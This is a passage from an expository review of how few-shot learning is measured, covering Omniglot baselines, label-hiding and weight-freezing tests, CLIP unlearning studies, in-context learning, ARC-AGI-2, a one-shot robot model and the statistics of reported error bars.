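Zou and Kurtz acknowledge that their program doesn't quite start from nothing. They chose to treat a character as a set of points in the plane, to describe it with a few blobs, and to allow for small shifts. They also picked the number of blobs and the size of the penalty by trying several values on a separate validation set, so other characters influenced the program, though only through those two numbers. They wrote that they knew of no other method that did as well from scratch. Yu and colleagues' program appears to do considerably better,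 although the trials weren't the same.

The strict view is a poor account of human learning, since nobody comes to an unfamiliar alphabet without having seen anything before. A program's 71.0% from one drawing and an experienced adult's 95.5% therefore measure different things. But scores from programs with no background training are a very good baseline for judging trained systems. On the popular 5-way test with characters from any alphabet, matching networks scored 98.1% after training on thousands of drawings, only three points more than Zou and Kurtz's program. On the harder 20-way test within one alphabet, prototypical networks trained on five alphabets scored about 70%, while the program with no background training scored 71.0% on similar trials.

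## Whether the labelled examples change the answer

A system that starts an episode with very good features may need little from the support set. Researchers can test this by removing something during the episode, such as the labels or the ability to adjust the network's weights, and measuring how far the score falls. If the score stays at 98%, the system didn't need what was removed to reach it.

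### Hiding the labels

Huang and colleagues illustrated the problem with two puzzles. In the first, the solver groups a few unlabelled drawings of Mongolian letters. Someone who can't read Mongolian can still do this, because they know what it means for two drawings to show the same character. The second puzzle has items that differ in shape, colour and border. The solver could group them by any of these, so they need labels to know which grouping is right.

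To find out whether existing benchmarks are more like the Mongolian puzzle, they built Centroid Networks. These are prototypical networks with the support labels hidden during the test. Training uses labels as usual. A 5-way 5-shot test episode then goes like this:

1. The network turns the 25 support images into embeddings.
2. A clustering program sorts the embeddings into five groups. It starts with five centres close together, shares the images out equally among them so that the distances are small, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats.
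3. The test program pairs the five clusters with the five classes in whichever way gets the most support images right.
4. The system gives each query the class of the nearest centre.

Step 3 uses the true labels, but only to name the clusters. There are 120 ways to match five clusters to five classes, compared with about 620 trillion ways to label 25 images with five in each class, so most of the information in the labels stays hidden.

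The table compares Centroid Networks with prototypical networks that receive the labels. All the tests have five examples per class.

| Test | With labels | Without labels | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way | 99.7% | 99.1% | 0.6 |
| Omniglot, 20-way | 98.9% | 98.1% | 0.8 |
| CUB, 5-way, four-layer network | 75.33% | 66.13% | 9.2 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way, four-layer network | 71.33% | 57.57% | 13.8 |
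| miniImageNet, 5-way, 12-layer network | 80.53% | 69.86% | 10.7 |
| tieredImageNet, 5-way, 12-layer network | 84.03% | 75.36% | 8.7 |

On Omniglot, hiding the labels lowers scores by less than one percentage point. A score of 99% on this test is therefore very weak evidence that a system can learn from labels. The labels clearly matter on photographs, but on miniImageNet the larger network still keeps about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing when they are hidden.

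Huang and colleagues also pointed out that their score of 75.36% on tieredImageNet beats several methods that use labels, including prototypical networks at 72.69% and relation networks at 71.32%. But Tian and colleagues list those two lower scores as results from four-layer networks, so network size could easily explain the difference.

The clustering program is given the number of classes and the number of images in each, and this information helps. Ordinary k-means clustering, which doesn't force groups to be the same size, scored 85.2% on 5-way Omniglot, compared with 98.9% for the equal-size version after the same training. On miniImageNet with a four-layer network, the scores were 39.4% and 54.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that their clustering method is also less likely to get stuck on a poor grouping. Someone with unsorted drawings usually wouldn't know the class sizes, so labels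 would help them more than the table suggests.

The test also can't be run with one example per class. Five support images would form five clusters of one image each, and pairing the clusters with the classes in step 3 would recover every label, so any system would score the same with and without labels. The Omniglot results therefore don't directly cover 1-shot episodes.

They don't cover the within-alphabet test either. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues clustered drawings of 20 to 47 characters at a time, all from a single alphabet that was absent from training. Their method put 86.8% of the drawings in the right cluster, compared with 99.1% when 20 characters came from any alphabet. Training on other characters therefore doesn't always enable a method to tell which new drawings show the same character.

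### Stopping the weights from changing

MAML seems to be a clearer case of learning during the test, because it adjusts the network's weights on the support set in every episode. To check whether these adjustments matter, Raghu and colleagues trained MAML as usual on miniImageNet, then froze some of the layers during the test. With one example per class, it scored 46.9% with nothing frozen, 46.5% with the first convolutional layer frozen, and 46.3% with all four convolutional layers frozen.

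With five examples, freezing all four layers lowered the score from 63.1% to 61.0%, so adjusting these layers helped a little more in that case. The final layer, which has to adapt to each episode's classes, was never frozen.

The researchers also compared the network's internal representations before and after the adjustments, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the final layer below 0.5. The pattern was the same a third of the way through training.

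This suggested a simpler version of MAML that adjusts only the final layer, in both training and testing. A further version removes the final layer after training and classifies each query by its cosine similarity to the support images, as matching networks do.

| What changes during the test | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
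|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 93.7% | 96.4% | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Final layer only | 96.2% | 98.0% | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| No weights | 96.7% | 98.0% | 48.0% | 62.2% |

On Omniglot, the simpler versions did better than MAML. So MAML's success on these benchmarks comes mostly from the features it learned before the episode starts. Adjusting only the final layer also made testing about four times as fast.

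The system in the bottom row does use the labelled examples. It copies its answers from them, and without labels it couldn't name any query. The experiment shows that it doesn't need to change its weights. Huang and colleagues asked instead whether a system needs to be told which support images belong together. A prototypical network's weights never change in the test, so it passes the first check automatically, but on photographs it still loses about ten points without labels.

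The inner adjustments did seem to matter in training. Raghu and colleagues classified images by the cosine similarity of their features on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet. Accuracy was 48.4% with features from MAML, 39.7% with those from an ordinary classifier, and 32.9% with those from an untrained network with random weights. Other researchers got very different results from ordinary classifiers, so these scores alone don't show that training on episodes has a clear advantage over ordinary training.

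### How good an ordinary classifier can be

The usual baseline is an ordinary classifier trained on the background classes. In each test episode, researchers keep its features fixed and fit a new final layer to the support images.

Chen and colleagues found that earlier papers had understated this baseline's accuracy. The published score on miniImageNet with five examples per class was 51.0%. Their version reached 54.5%, and 62.5% once they randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images, as was standard for the competing methods. The next table shows their results for 5-way episodes with five examples per class. In the last column, the networks trained on miniImageNet but classified birds.

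| Method | miniImageNet, four-layer network | miniImageNet, 18-layer network | miniImageNet to CUB, 18-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 62.5% | 74.3% | 65.6% |
| Ordinary classifier with cosine similarity | 66.4% | 75.7% | 62.0% |
| Matching networks | 63.5% | 68.9% | 53.1% |
| Prototypical networks | 64.2% | 73.7% | 62.0% |
| MAML | 62.7% | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| Relation networks | 66.6% | 69.8% | 57.7% |

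With the small network, the plain classifier came last, though not by much. With the larger network, it beat all four meta-learning methods, and its lead was clearer when the test switched to birds.

But the ordinary classifier didn't always do better. When the 18-layer networks were both trained and tested on birds, matching networks scored 73.5% with one example per class and the ordinary classifier 65.5%. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, the ordinary classifier scored 94.9%, while the meta-learning methods scored between 97.2% and 98.6%. Chen and colleagues attributed the Omniglot result to not having used altered training images for characters. With five examples per class, every method scored above 99% on Omniglot, so they differed by less than one percentage point.

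A year later, Tian and colleagues made a stronger case for the ordinary classifier. They trained a 12-layer network on the background classes, then fitted a linear classifier to its features in each episode. On miniImageNet, this scored 62.0% with one example per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, the method with the closest scores, also fits a linear classifier in each episode but trains its network on episodes. It scored 62.6% and 78.6%.

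On miniImageNet, the basic version scored slightly below MetaOptNet with one example and slightly above it with five. To beat MetaOptNet on both, Tian and colleagues added a step called self-distillation. They trained a second network of the same design to match the first one's predicted probabilities as well as the true labels. The probabilities contain extra information, for example that a goat looks more like a horse than like an aeroplane. Self-distillation raised the scores to 64.8% with one example and 82.1% with five.

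The basic version did better on larger benchmarks. On tieredImageNet with one example per class, it scored 69.7%, more than three points above any earlier method in the comparison. On Meta-Dataset, it averaged 68.0% after training on ImageNet alone. The comparison average was 60.9%, even though it used the best result for each dataset from seven methods and three network designs.

The baseline's score depends heavily on who builds it. With four-layer networks on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, features from an ordinary classifier scored 39.7% for Raghu and colleagues, 42.1% for Chen and colleagues and 55.3% for Tian and colleagues. MAML scored between 46% and 49% in these papers, so it beats the two weaker baselines but not the strongest. The networks had different numbers of filters, and the researchers used the features differently. For example, Tian and colleagues rescaled every embedding to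 the same length, which added almost three points in their tests with a 12-layer network. A large reported improvement over "an ordinary classifier" may therefore be due to a weak baseline.

### Where the examples do more work

One reply is that good features are a legitimate way to learn quickly. A person who already knows what distinguishes one letter from another doesn't need to relearn how to see for each new alphabet. Tian and colleagues similarly argued that a system can "learn to learn" simply by acquiring a good representation. They also said their results did not refute meta-learning in general, since methods such as MAML might still be better for other problems, such as learning to act by trial and error.

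A high score means that the system sorts new classes correctly, which seems to be enough if that is all the user wants. But the score is weak evidence that the system has learned a general procedure for learning, because a fixed set of features would produce the same result.

Even with fixed features, the labelled examples contribute more as their number grows. In Tian and colleagues' tests on miniImageNet with one example per class, copying the label of the nearest support image scored 56.3% and fitting a linear classifier scored 58.7%. With five examples per class, copying the nearest label scored 70.0% and the linear classifier scored 78.3%. Five examples give some indication of which features matter for the class, whereas a single example is mostly useful for comparison.

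Another reply, *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (Miranda, Wang and Koyejo, 2021), argues that MAML reuses features on miniImageNet because the tasks there require little else. The paper measures how much the network's internal representations change during adaptation, on a scale where 0 means no change. On miniImageNet, Raghu and colleagues measured a change of about 0.1.

Miranda and colleagues then trained MAML on artificial tasks that required predicting a curve's values from a few points. They generated each curve with a small random network whose early layers differed from task to task, so that one fixed set of features shouldn't suit them all. After training on 200 such curves, the change was 0.36. After training on an unlimited supply of sine waves, it was 0.44.

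The results show that MAML can change its features substantially when the tasks vary enough, but they show less clearly whether the changes help. Networks that had overfitted their training tasks also changed a lot, and increasing the number of adjustment steps from one to 32 neither changed the features much further nor improved performance. The tasks also involved predicting numbers, so it isn't clear what an image benchmark with enough variety would look like. Miranda and colleagues suspected that even Meta-Dataset wasn't varied enough.

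Image benchmarks provide better evidence that labels matter more when the test comes from a different domain than the training data. Huang and colleagues found that, for a four-layer network trained on birds, hiding the labels in a test on new birds lowered the score by 9.2 points. When the network was trained on miniImageNet instead, hiding them lowered the score by 15.5 points, from 62.5% to 47.0%. Features learned from general photographs presumably group birds by things like pose and background as well as by species, and without labels the system has no way to select the right grouping.

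Hiding the labels lowered accuracy even more on Meta-Dataset. After training on ImageNet, prototypical networks scored 46.1% on traffic signs with labels and 22.0% without. Part of this drop must come from the format, which has more candidates and uneven class sizes. On new ImageNet classes, where the domain hadn't changed, hiding the labels still lowered accuracy by 17.7 points.

Adjusting the network also becomes more useful after a change of domain, especially when there are more examples. With ten examples per class, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues gained 10.15 points from further training on the support set when the network had been pre-trained on another domain, and 3.19 when it had been pre-trained on the same one. Chen and colleagues got a similar result on the move from miniImageNet to birds, where matching networks improved considerably with a new final layer, as did MAML with 100 adjustment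 steps. Such adjustment could make prototypical networks worse when the domain stayed the same.

*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) reports larger gains from adjusting the whole network. A 12-layer network trained with MAML on miniImageNet scored 59.7% when it picked the nearest class average and 73.1% after fine-tuning on the support images. Across seven trained networks, fine-tuning added between 6.6 and 13.5 points. By contrast, Tian and colleagues found that a frozen network did better than a fine-tuned one of the same design on 1-shot miniImageNet, at 61.1% to 57.7%. Evidence from one benchmark that adaptation is unnecessary therefore can't be carried over to another.

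A change of domain does not always favour the ordinary classifier either. Chen and colleagues also trained on Omniglot, without its Latin letters, and tested on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and English letters. With one example per class, the ordinary classifier scored 63.9% and the meta-learning methods scored between 70.4% and 75.6%. With five examples per class, all the methods, including the ordinary classifier, scored within three points of each other.

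### Whether training on episodes helps

*Episode-specific Fine-tuning for Metric-based Few-shot Learners with Optimization-based Training* (2025) describes training on episodes as widely adopted and effective. It explains that the principle requires the same numbers of ways and shots in training as in the test. Researchers don't always follow this rule. Snell and colleagues, for example, used larger episodes in training than in the test.

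One practical argument against episodes is that they waste comparisons. A training episode might have five classes, with five support images and 15 queries per class. A matching network compares every query with every support image, which gives 1,875 pairs. But the 100 images form 4,950 pairs, and the network could learn from all of them. *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-shot Learning* (2020) tested versions of matching and prototypical networks that train without dividing images into support images and queries. Their accuracy was competitive with recent methods on miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet.

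Training on episodes can still help after ordinary training. In *Meta-Baseline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that ran the 2019 comparison, trained an ordinary classifier, then continued training the same network on episodes. The network classified queries by cosine similarity to the class averages both before and after this second stage, so only the training differed.

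| Test, 5-way | Ordinary training | With episodes added |
|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| tieredImageNet, 1-shot | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| tieredImageNet, 5-shot | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet with 800 training classes, 1-shot | 86.1% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet with 800 training classes, 5-shot | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The gains are mostly in the 1-shot tests. During the episode stage, the network could keep improving on new images of the training classes while getting worse on new classes. Skipping the ordinary training also improved results on the training classes and made them much worse on new classes. The researchers explain this by saying that episodes make features better suited to few-shot tasks, while ordinary training makes them carry over better to new classes.

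Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled the matter, partly because the studies test different things. In *TinyViT-Batten* (2025), a study of brain scans from children with Batten disease, training on episodes gave about 4% higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, with only about 405 training images. This suggests that episodes can help when data are scarce. It doesn't show how well the system would learn a new disease, because the training and test sets had the same two classes, Batten disease and healthy controls.

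Other studies have looked at how varied the training data are. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025), a paper on recognising crops in satellite data, cites a 2023 comparison by Miranda and others in which an ordinary pre-trained network, on average, beat MAML on datasets with little variety and lost to it on datasets with a lot. *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025) cautions that this comparison covered only MAML, which it calls the simplest meta-learning algorithm.

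Variety among the training tasks may matter less than their similarity to the test tasks. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared two ways of choosing training tasks. One gave every task an equal chance of being chosen, and the other favoured variety by drawing equally from each group of similar tasks. Performance depended more on how closely the mix of training tasks matched the test tasks than on how varied it was.

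The results for photographs fit this explanation. Adding episodes gained 4.3 points on miniImageNet, which has 64 training classes, and 3.6 on the 800-class version of ImageNet, but only 0.5 on tieredImageNet, which has 351 training classes. The gain doesn't shrink steadily as the number of training classes grows. MiniImageNet and the 800-class version both split their classes at random, so their test classes tend to have closer relatives in training than tieredImageNet's do.

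## When a pretrained model may already know the test classes

Omniglot and its successors come with a published list of training classes, so anyone can check that the test classes aren't on it. Large pretrained models have no such list. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on a very large collection of web images and captions that it has not published. Researchers often tune CLIP on a few labelled photographs of each bird species or car model and report the result as few-shot classification. But CLIP's training data very likely included captioned photographs of the same species and car models.

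"Few-shot" has therefore changed its meaning. In the older benchmarks, the system had only a few labelled examples of a class in total, whereas a pretrained model gets its few examples after pre-training on an unknown number of others from the same class.

The problem is worse when the classes are labeled with their ordinary names. The labels in an Omniglot episode are arbitrary numbers, so even a system that had trained on the test characters would need the support set to learn which number goes with which character. CLIP can use class names to classify a photograph of a dog without any examples. It turns a phrase such as "a photo of a beagle" into a list of numbers for each candidate breed, does the same with the photograph, and picks the closest phrase. If CLIP learned about beagles from captions, it can name one before the test supplies any examples.

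### Unlearning the test classes

Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tried to measure how much this earlier exposure contributes to few-shot scores. They couldn't retrain CLIP without the test classes, because the training data aren't public and retraining would take too much computation. Instead, they made CLIP forget the classes and ran the usual few-shot methods on the resulting model.

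They did this for seven datasets, one at a time: dog breeds, car models, flowers, aircraft, the birds of CUB, human actions, and Caltech101, a set of 101 object categories. For the dogs, the procedure went like this:

1. The program estimated how much each of CLIP's weights mattered for recognising the dogs (call this F) and how much it mattered for some other datasets that CLIP was supposed to remember, such as the flowers and birds (call this R).
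2. If F was many times larger than R, the program multiplied the weight by λR/F, where λ is a setting for the strength of the effect. With λ = 1, a weight that mattered 20 times as much for dogs as for the rest shrank to a twentieth of its size. All other weights stayed as they were.
3. The researchers tested the altered CLIP on five further datasets, including food and satellite images, to see whether it had lost anything else.
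4. They tuned it with each few-shot method on one, two, four, eight or 16 labelled photographs per breed, then tested it on new photographs of the same breeds.

CLIP's accuracy from class names alone, averaged over the seven datasets, fell from 62.3% to 3.5%. It fell by less than 3% on the other five datasets.

Kravets and colleagues then ran 13 published methods. CoOp, one of the best known, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and uses the examples to look for numbers that work better than the words "a photo of a". Its accuracy, averaged over all datasets and numbers of examples, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. The average for all 13 methods fell from about 71% to about 13%, and the best method reached only 21.5%.

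The researchers' own method, SEPRES, held up much better, falling from 75.4% to 56.4%. It tunes how CLIP processes both phrases and images. It can also directly adjust the list of numbers that represents each class, so the class name alone doesn't determine that representation. The table shows both methods' average accuracy.

| Labelled examples per class | CoOp, original CLIP | CoOp, after unlearning | SEPRES, original CLIP | SEPRES, after unlearning |
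|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (names only) | 62.3% | 3.5% | 62.3% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 64.0% | 8.1% | 68.5% | 32.7% |
| 2 | 67.8% | 12.0% | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| 4 | 71.7% | 15.7% | 75.3% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 75.4% | 19.1% | 79.0% | 68.7% |
| 16 | 78.5% | 22.0% | 82.3% | 76.9% |

In the columns for the original CLIP, before unlearning, the model scored 62.3% with no examples and 64.0% with one example per class, a gain of less than two points. With CoCoOp, one of the other methods, the single example lowered the score to 58.3%. Each dataset has at least 100 classes, so guessing would score 1% or less, and comparing 64.0% with that figure would overstate what the model learned from the example. The better baseline for a pretrained model's few-shot score is its own score with no examples.

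### How far to trust the drop

CoOp's 15.3% would show that CoOp can hardly learn a new class if unlearning had removed the test classes and nothing else, but that is difficult to establish. The five further datasets cover food, satellite images, textures, scenes and diseased plants, so unlearning could have removed much of CLIP's ability to recognize dogs in general, or animals with fur, without noticeably lowering its scores on any of them.

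The test is also harsher than a standard benchmark in one respect, because the unlearned CLIP loses every dog breed in the dataset at once, much as in Vinyals and colleagues' test on dogs. A system tested on CUB, by contrast, has usually trained on other bird species.

The size of the drop also depends on how far the researchers take the unlearning. When they continued until CLIP had lost 25% of its general knowledge, CoOp's average roughly halved, to 8.0%, while SEPRES still reached 48.9%.

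To test whether unlearning a class is a fair substitute for never having seen it, Kravets and colleagues trained small versions of CLIP from scratch on ImageNet. Some networks never saw one group of classes (dogs, birds or vehicles), while others trained on everything and then unlearned that group. If the substitute is fair, few-shot methods should score about the same on both kinds of network.

The 13 published methods had similar average scores in both conditions. By the figures in the paper, they averaged 6.7% when training had excluded the classes and 7.0% when the network had unlearned them. This is weak evidence that unlearning is equivalent to exclusion, because the networks that had never seen the classes already scored between 6% and 8% on them with no examples. Tuning had added almost nothing, and scores this low could easily be close even if the two procedures were not equivalent.

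SEPRES scored higher on unlearned classes than on excluded ones, averaging 25.3% compared with 15.7%. With 16 examples per class, the scores were 41.8% and 24.0%. The unlearned networks must have kept something useful for recognising the classes, which SEPRES could recover. The more serious problem may therefore be that unlearning removes too little, in which case the 56.4% overestimates how well SEPRES would do on truly new classes.

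The flower results suggest that CLIP could still tell flowers apart after unlearning. With 16 examples per class, SEPRES scored 97.5% with the original CLIP and 97.6% after unlearning, while CoOp fell from 96.8% to 48.0%. Unlearning may mostly have cut the link between the flowers and their names, which CoOp depends on and SEPRES can replace. This can't be the whole explanation, because TaskRes, which also shifts the class numbers directly, averaged only 9.4%. It would help to test a plain classifier on the unlearned image features without the names, as in Tian and colleagues' experiments, but none of the 13 methods works that way.

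The study gives strong evidence that ordinary few-shot scores with CLIP depend largely on what CLIP learned in pretraining. Its results are much less reliable for predicting how well any particular method would learn a new class.

### Examples in a prompt

Language models changed the meaning of "few-shot" again. In 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. To make the model translate a word, for example, they could write a few words with their translations into the prompt, add the new word, and let the model continue the text, without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

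"One-shot" in this usage means one worked example of the task in total, not one per class. A ten-shot prompt for sorting film reviews into positive and negative might contain five examples of each, which the older benchmarks would call 2-way 5-shot. The tasks weren't necessarily new to the model, because a model trained on a large part of the web has been trained on many translations and film reviews.

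Perhaps, then, the examples only indicate which familiar task to do. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving the examples random labels, so that a glowing review might be marked "negative". On a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy barely fell, so the models made little use of which label went with which text. The examples still helped by showing which labels were possible, what the texts looked like and what form the answer should take. Huang and colleagues had found something similar on Omniglot, where hiding the labels of the support images lowered accuracy by less than one point.

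Another approach is to compare tasks by age. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, found that language models did better on datasets published before their training data was collected than on datasets published afterwards. The newer datasets might just be harder, though the researchers tried to account for that. On classification tasks too recent to have been in the training data, the models rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, whether or not the prompt included examples.

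These results come from GPT-3 and other models of its time, and the finding about labels doesn't hold for all later ones. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". Small models mostly followed the ordinary meaning of the words, but large ones could follow the swapped labels, which requires learning the pairing from the examples.

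Model size has a similar effect in models that accept images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, showed models pictures that contradict general knowledge, such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs they could see, the models often answered "2". The researchers then added up to 32 other pictures with correct answers to the prompt. With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on the contradictory pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. This difference suggests that the model learned more than the answer format, which should have helped about equally on both kinds of picture.

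A smaller model with 32 billion parameters gained 15.1 points on the contradictory pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. The smallest models gained less, and shuffling the example labels hardly affected them, much as in the 2022 experiments.

The larger models clearly use the content of the examples. Wang and colleagues argue that these models could already count legs, rather than learning to do so from 16 pictures, and that the examples made them rely on the image instead of stored knowledge about peacocks. Examples helped less where the underlying skill was weak. A gain from examples can therefore be large and real even if the model has learned no new class or skill.

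### What makes a model learn from its examples

Nobody designed GPT-3 to learn from examples in its prompt. Omniglot is convenient for studying where this ability came from, because researchers can control exactly which characters appear in a network's training data and how often.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that the answer lay in the training text. An unusual name tends to occur several times in one article and then not again for a long time, a pattern they call burstiness. They imitated this pattern with Omniglot drawings, using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They gave it eight drawings, each followed by its label, and had it label a ninth.

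Each character kept the same label throughout training, unlike in ordinary few-shot episodes. The network could succeed either by gradually memorising every character's label or by looking for a matching drawing among the eight. In the bursty sequences, the character to be labelled appeared three times among the eight. So did another character, so that picking the most frequent label wouldn't work.

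After training, two tests showed whether the network relied on the examples it was given or on its memory of the training characters. The first used two characters it had never seen, with four drawings of each and the labels 0 and 1 newly assigned, so only the examples could help. The second used familiar characters, but none of the eight examples showed the character to be labelled, so the network had to rely on memory.

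More burstiness made the network rely more on the examples and less on memory. Increasing the number of training characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored copies, had the same effect. So did giving a character several possible labels and using all 20 drawings of each character instead of one.

In most of these experiments, learning one approach made the network worse at the other. It learned both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly like words in a language, where the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one. In that case, it memorised the common characters and used the examples for new ones. Recurrent networks, an older design, never did better than chance on the new characters.

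Chan and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the view that language models merely draw on their training data. The results show that a transformer can learn new classes from a prompt without having been trained on episodes, but they don't establish whether a particular language model does so on a particular task.

The ability can also fade. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that it often appeared early in training, but the network later came to rely on memory instead, even as its training error kept falling. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found the same effect using 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones. The network at first learned the rare characters from its examples, but did so less as the training data grew from 10,000 to a million samples.

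The strategy that replaces this ability combines memory with information from the prompt's examples. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a very small network with two example drawings per sequence. Late in training, they swapped the labels of the two examples, and the network ignored the swap and gave the label it had learned. Yet when the correct label was missing from the prompt, it could barely name a familiar character. The network was taking the possible labels from the examples and using its weights to match one to the character.

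That resembles what Min and colleagues saw in language models, which needed the possible labels but not the correct pairing of labels with inputs. The similarity is only suggestive, since this network had two layers and only labelled characters.

Architecture also affects how well a model learns from examples in its input. In Kapl, Maile and colleagues' *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), networks that reused or copied their own layers kept more of this ability than a standard network of the same depth. But when the labels changed in every sequence, which made memorising them useless, all the designs eventually reached almost 100%. Training on episodes also makes memorising labels useless. Training on web data doesn't guarantee this, so a test with familiar classes and their usual labels can't show whether the model learned from the examples.

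### Current models on Omniglot

No one appears to have published a score for a current multimodal model (one that takes both images and text) on Omniglot's original within-alphabet test. The closest experiment used the same characters for a different task. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) paired one drawing of each of the 1,623 characters with a second image and asked models whether rotating the first could produce the second. The second image was either the same drawing, rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, or a rotated drawing of another character.

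Guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 75.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.9%, though newer models have since overtaken both. Gemini was nearly always right when the characters differed, but it recognised only 55% of the true rotations. Qiu and colleagues report that the models did better with familiar scripts such as Latin than with rarer ones such as Grantha, and conclude that they rely on familiarity. The evidence for that is mixed, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini both did worse on a separate set of handwritten English letters than on Omniglot as a whole.

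These scores are weak evidence of one-shot classification ability. A rotated copy has the same pen strokes as the drawing it was made from, whereas the original test requires matching upright drawings by two different people, so a model could do well on one and poorly on the other. A high score on the original test would now need careful interpretation, because Omniglot has been online for more than a decade and its drawings may well be in the training data. Using new characters from an invented alphabet would reduce this problem.

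### New rules in every task

ARC-AGI-2 avoids the problem of familiar classes by having no classes. Each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, where the second grid follows from the first by a rule such as "keep only the largest shape and turn it red". The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from task to task, and the organisers keep the official test tasks private. Random guessing has almost no chance of success, since a ten-by-ten grid in ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways.

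OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the test when Chollet and colleagues introduced it in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said in a statement that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

A model can't get from 3% to 95.8% on such tasks just by recognising things it can already name. If the test tasks stayed private, it has to work out each task's rule from the examples given, so the result is better evidence of learning from a few examples than any CLIP score on birds or dogs. It also shows that at least some large models can use new examples, despite what the experiments of 2022 and 2023 might have suggested.

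The rise doesn't show that the model needs little data overall. A new rule can consist of familiar parts, such as counting, symmetry or filling in a shape, just as a new Omniglot character consists of familiar strokes. ARC-AGI-2 also has public tasks, which developers can use like a background set, along with similar tasks they generate themselves.

The two scores also don't show what caused the improvement. Better general reasoning, more practice on grid puzzles and more computation per task could all have contributed. Separating these causes would require comparing versions of the same model with and without the practice, or testing it on equally simple rules in a form that no developer had prepared for. The 95.8% score measures what the model can do with the examples, but without a list of what it trained on, readers can't tell how much experience that took.

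### One demonstration for a robot

Robotics companies now also use the term "one-shot". In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a robot model that attempts a task after a single demonstration. A person with handheld grippers or the robot itself records the demonstration, which lasts three to 12 seconds and goes into the model's 30-second memory without changing its weights. On ten short tasks that the company calls simple, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10%. The company's examples include opening jars and taking money out of a wallet.

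The success rate rose to 83% with about 50 demonstrations per task and ten adjustments that changed the weights by less than 0.15% in total. Generalist AI calls this few-shot learning.

As with GPT-3, nobody trained the model specifically to learn from demonstrations. The company suggests that its recordings of physical work may be bursty in the way Chan and colleagues described, but it hasn't tested this.

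The 59% isn't comparable with an Omniglot score, because the robot doesn't choose among N candidates and there is no simple chance level. A better baseline would be the robot's success rate on the same ten tasks when given a spoken instruction or a demonstration of a different task, but the company reports neither.

It is also unclear how new the tasks were. The model had trained for more than eight months on activities recorded in homes, warehouses and factories. Generalist AI says it didn't deliberately include the test tasks in this data and chose prompts without regard to what the data contained. The data could easily have included opening a jar. The company itself describes learning from so little as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

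## How certain the reported number is

Few-shot papers usually report a score with an error bar, such as 79.59% ± 0.52. The error bar reflects only the variation from choosing episodes at random. It leaves out the choice of test images and any search for good settings, which often matter more.

### The usual error bar

Suppose a system scores 88%, 92%, 80%, 96% and 84% in five episodes. The average is 88%, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the episodes differ, is 6.3 points. The usual formula for T episodes is

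average ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √T

Five episodes give 88% ± 5.5, and 600 episodes with the same spread would give 88% ± 0.5. The factor of 1.96 makes this a 95% interval, meaning that if researchers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

The error bar shows how precisely the average accuracy is known, not how much accuracy varies between episodes. In this example, the average is known to within half a point, but accuracy on individual episodes ranges from about 76% to 100%. Someone who has collected only one support set could get an accuracy anywhere in that range.

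### Episodes that reuse the same images

The formula counts every episode as new evidence, but test programs normally draw each episode from the full set of test images, so the same images appear in many episodes.

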